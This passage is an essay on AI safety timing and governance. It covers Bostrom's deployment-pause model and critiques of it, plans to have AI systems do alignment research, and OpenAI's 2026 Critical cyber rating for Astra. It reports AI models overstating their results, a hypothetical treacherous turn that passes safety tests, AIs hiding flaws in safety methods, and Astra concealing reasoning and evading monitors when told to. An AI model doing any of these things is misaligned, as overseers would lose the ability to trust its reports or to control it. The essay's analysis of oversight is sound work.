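In a more detailed version, Bostrom assumes that safety research speeds up once a developer has built AGI but not yet released it, because researchers can then study the real system and use it in their work. He expects very rapid progress for weeks or months and fast progress for about another year, after which the easier problems run out. In many of his scenarios, it is therefore best to reach AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, a plan he calls "swift to harbor, slow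 to berth". He warns that a pause could backfire. For example, if it came too early, people might see no point in it and refuse a later pause that they need.

This plan puts much of the safety work at the most dangerous moment. Researchers would be studying a system close to the critical threshold, so they would already need reliable tests and a way to contain it. When Bostrom adds safety tests to his model, a system with an 80% chance of causing a catastrophe fails each test 80% of the time. But a system making the treacherous turn that Bostrom described in 2014 would pass. The pause could also be hard to arrange, since he thinks the leading developer is only a few months ahead of its rivals. A pause of a year would probably need the rivals' agreement or a government's order.

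The Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations and people's wishes for them. He also thinks nobody should take such a gamble unless a solid majority of the world's population consents. Bostrom says that he has left future people for later work and that his models do not by themselves support any policy. Haggstrom replies that Bostrom is still responsible for choosing which calculation to publish first.

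Leaving out future generations makes a large difference. A commenter on the LessWrong version of Bostrom's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* suggested assuming that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of everyone who comes after them. In the example where the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, they would then wait about 20 years instead of nine, and the risk at launch would be 6% instead of 19%.

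If the aim is humanity's survival, the drawback of delay is that something else might wipe people out first. Binder (2021) compares these two dangers in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, and was surprised by how easily it could be rational to accept an AI risk of a few percent. If other dangers have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year, the best wait in the same example is about 38 years. At 1%, it is about 17 years. People who agree about every technical fact could therefore want launch dates decades apart because they disagree about whose interests count.

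Other commenters complained that Bostrom gives too little weight to ways of extending life without superintelligence. He replied that longevity research has been slow, but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. He considers this another reason to pause as late as possible. Some commenters also pointed out that outcomes worse than death are possible, because a few people in control of a superintelligence could enslave everyone else.

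### Having AI do the safety research

In July 2023, OpenAI gave itself four years to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence. It announced a team for this called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had already secured. The team planned to build an AI about as good as a person at alignment research, check that it was trustworthy, and then run many copies of it.

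In December 2023 the team published an experiment on what it called weak-to-strong generalisation. It trained GPT-4 on answers from a model about as capable as GPT-2. The weaker model stood in for people supervising an AI much smarter than they are. On language tasks GPT-4 did much better than its weak supervisor, typically performing between the levels of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, but worse than when it was trained on correct answers.

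Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year into its four-year plan, which had a deadline of July 2027. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. The disbanding is good evidence that a company can set a safety deadline and then abandon the effort to meet it, though it reveals little about whether the team's research plan would have worked.

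Work on the idea continued after the team disbanded. In 2026 Anthropic had nine AI agents work in parallel on weak-to-strong supervision, each starting from a different research direction. This problem suits AI agents because researchers already know the correct answers and can score each attempt. Nobody would know the correct answers when supervising a real superintelligence.

AI already speeds up a good deal of AI research. In *Import AI 455*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) reported that most people he meets at leading AI companies now write code entirely through AI, and increasingly use it to test and check that code. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), an automated system tested many ideas from language models and kept the ones that worked. It found a method for the later stages of training that scored 69.4%, compared with 48.0% for a standard one.

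Inventing something as good as a recent human breakthrough is harder. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* reported a test in which two models had to devise a training method as good as one that people had recently invented and the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the method and still didn't fully solve the task. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that none of six models in a separate November test met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

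The low scores may not last long, because models are improving fast. The models' reports in the October test also overstated their results, which is more worrying for safety research. People who rely on AI for this research will read far more reports than they can check, and a model can mislead them even if it has no hidden aims.

Better AI researchers would also speed up AI development. If they doubled the speed of both, the safety research in the original example would take 2.5 years and the threshold would arrive in one to four years, so the chance of safety research finishing late would stay at 50%. If they doubled the speed of development but made safety research only 1.5 times as fast, that chance would rise to 78%. The plan therefore depends on giving safety research more of the benefit than development, for instance by reserving computing power for it, as OpenAI promised in 2023.

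Yudkowsky and other critics object that using AIs to do safety research is circular. People would have to trust the AIs before relying on their work, but making AI trustworthy is the problem the research is supposed to solve. An AI with hidden aims could propose a safety method and conceal a flaw in it. I. J. Good's hope that a docile machine would explain how to control it has the same problem, because people would already have to trust the machine to trust its explanation.

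Defenders of the plan reply that the first AIs to do safety research would not need to be superintelligent. People would only have to align a system about as capable as themselves, which they could still monitor and switch off, and it could then help them align a slightly better one. They could also check its work, because checking an idea is often easier than thinking of it.

This reply works well for research that people or programs can check, such as a mathematical proof or a repair to a security system. It is much weaker for a claim that some training method will keep a superintelligence honest, since nobody can test that until a superintelligence exists. Checking also takes time. If AI did five years of research in six months and people took two years to check it, the work would take 2.5 years. That would be a great improvement, as long as AI development didn't speed up too and reviewers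 didn't skip checks to meet the deadline.

### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

In August 2026 OpenAI had to apply the rule that safeguards must be in place before a model reaches a threshold. Under its first safety framework, from December 2023, OpenAI would continue developing a model only if safeguards kept its risk at "high" or below. The version in force by 2026, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the High level needs strong safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level also needs them during development, which OpenAI must halt until it has specified the safeguards.

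For cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction. People could still switch off a Critical model, so this level differs from the critical threshold above which people can no longer stop a system. But a Critical model that broke out could do great damage before people stopped it.

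In February 2026, six months before a model came close to Critical in cybersecurity, OpenAI released the first model that it treated as High. That gave it some warning, but it would already have needed to be working on any Critical safeguard that took longer than six months to build. The existing standards were also in dispute. A 2025 forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, complained that it was very unclear how much assurance even the High level required. Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI said the wording was ambiguous.

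OpenAI may also have disbanded the preparedness team, which is responsible for the framework. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI did so in July, but OpenAI says the team remains.

On 7 August the company announced, in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out a Critical rating for its new model, Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before. That statement and two later ones show what was ready:

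| Safeguard | When OpenAI reached its conclusion | What OpenAI did next |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | It covered internal use and the main training runs, but not every run in which a model used tools | It extended monitoring to all of Astra's work with tools |
| Isolation of test and training machines | OpenAI was still introducing stricter controls | It paused work that did not meet them, and much of it was still on hold on 18 August |
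| Protection against misuse | OpenAI had built it for models at the High level | It strengthened the protection and judged it sufficient on 1 September |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some training and a longer hold on the largest planned run. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the two-week pause followed the attack on Hugging Face. The company restarted the large run on 28 August, confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, and released Astra on 3 September.

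The framework did some good. OpenAI tested the model before release, published its findings, and accepted delays and costs. It estimates that monitoring alone adds about 20% to the computing used by the work it monitors. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that OpenAI might be the first leading company to commit to slowing work on its own model because of the model's hacking ability. Anthropic, which in February had dropped its promise to pause, said in mid-August that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its latest report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

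But OpenAI did not have the safeguards ready before the threshold. It learned that Astra might be Critical after the model already had the ability, and then took another 25 days to reach safeguards it considered sufficient for release. Part of the urgency came from an attack by a different model, not from the framework. The framework let OpenAI leave the Critical safeguards unspecified until a model needed them, so the company could follow it and still finish them too late. Astra stayed under control, so the result was an expensive delay, but a model that people could no longer stop would have had those weeks to act.

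Much of this work could have been done earlier, because isolating test machines and monitoring every run that uses tools don't require knowledge of Astra. Testing Astra's behavior did have to wait for Astra. OpenAI was still announcing protections months later. On 18 November it described a system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026).

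Safeguards can also become less effective as models improve. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra respects limits better than its predecessor, but has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to reveal incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade the company's monitors, it sometimes succeeded. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that the most advanced models are becoming harder to oversee.

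OpenAI is rewriting the framework now that its models are reaching the thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The 2025 version also has a Critical level for self-improvement. A model would reach it by doing AI research better than any human scientist, or by producing new generations of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 (for example, in four weeks) for several months. OpenAI wrote that it must make significant progress on the safeguards by the earlier High level, because at the Critical level new dangers could appear faster than it could find and fix them. It set no such early milestone for the Critical cybersecurity safeguards, and had to build many of them after Astra arrived.
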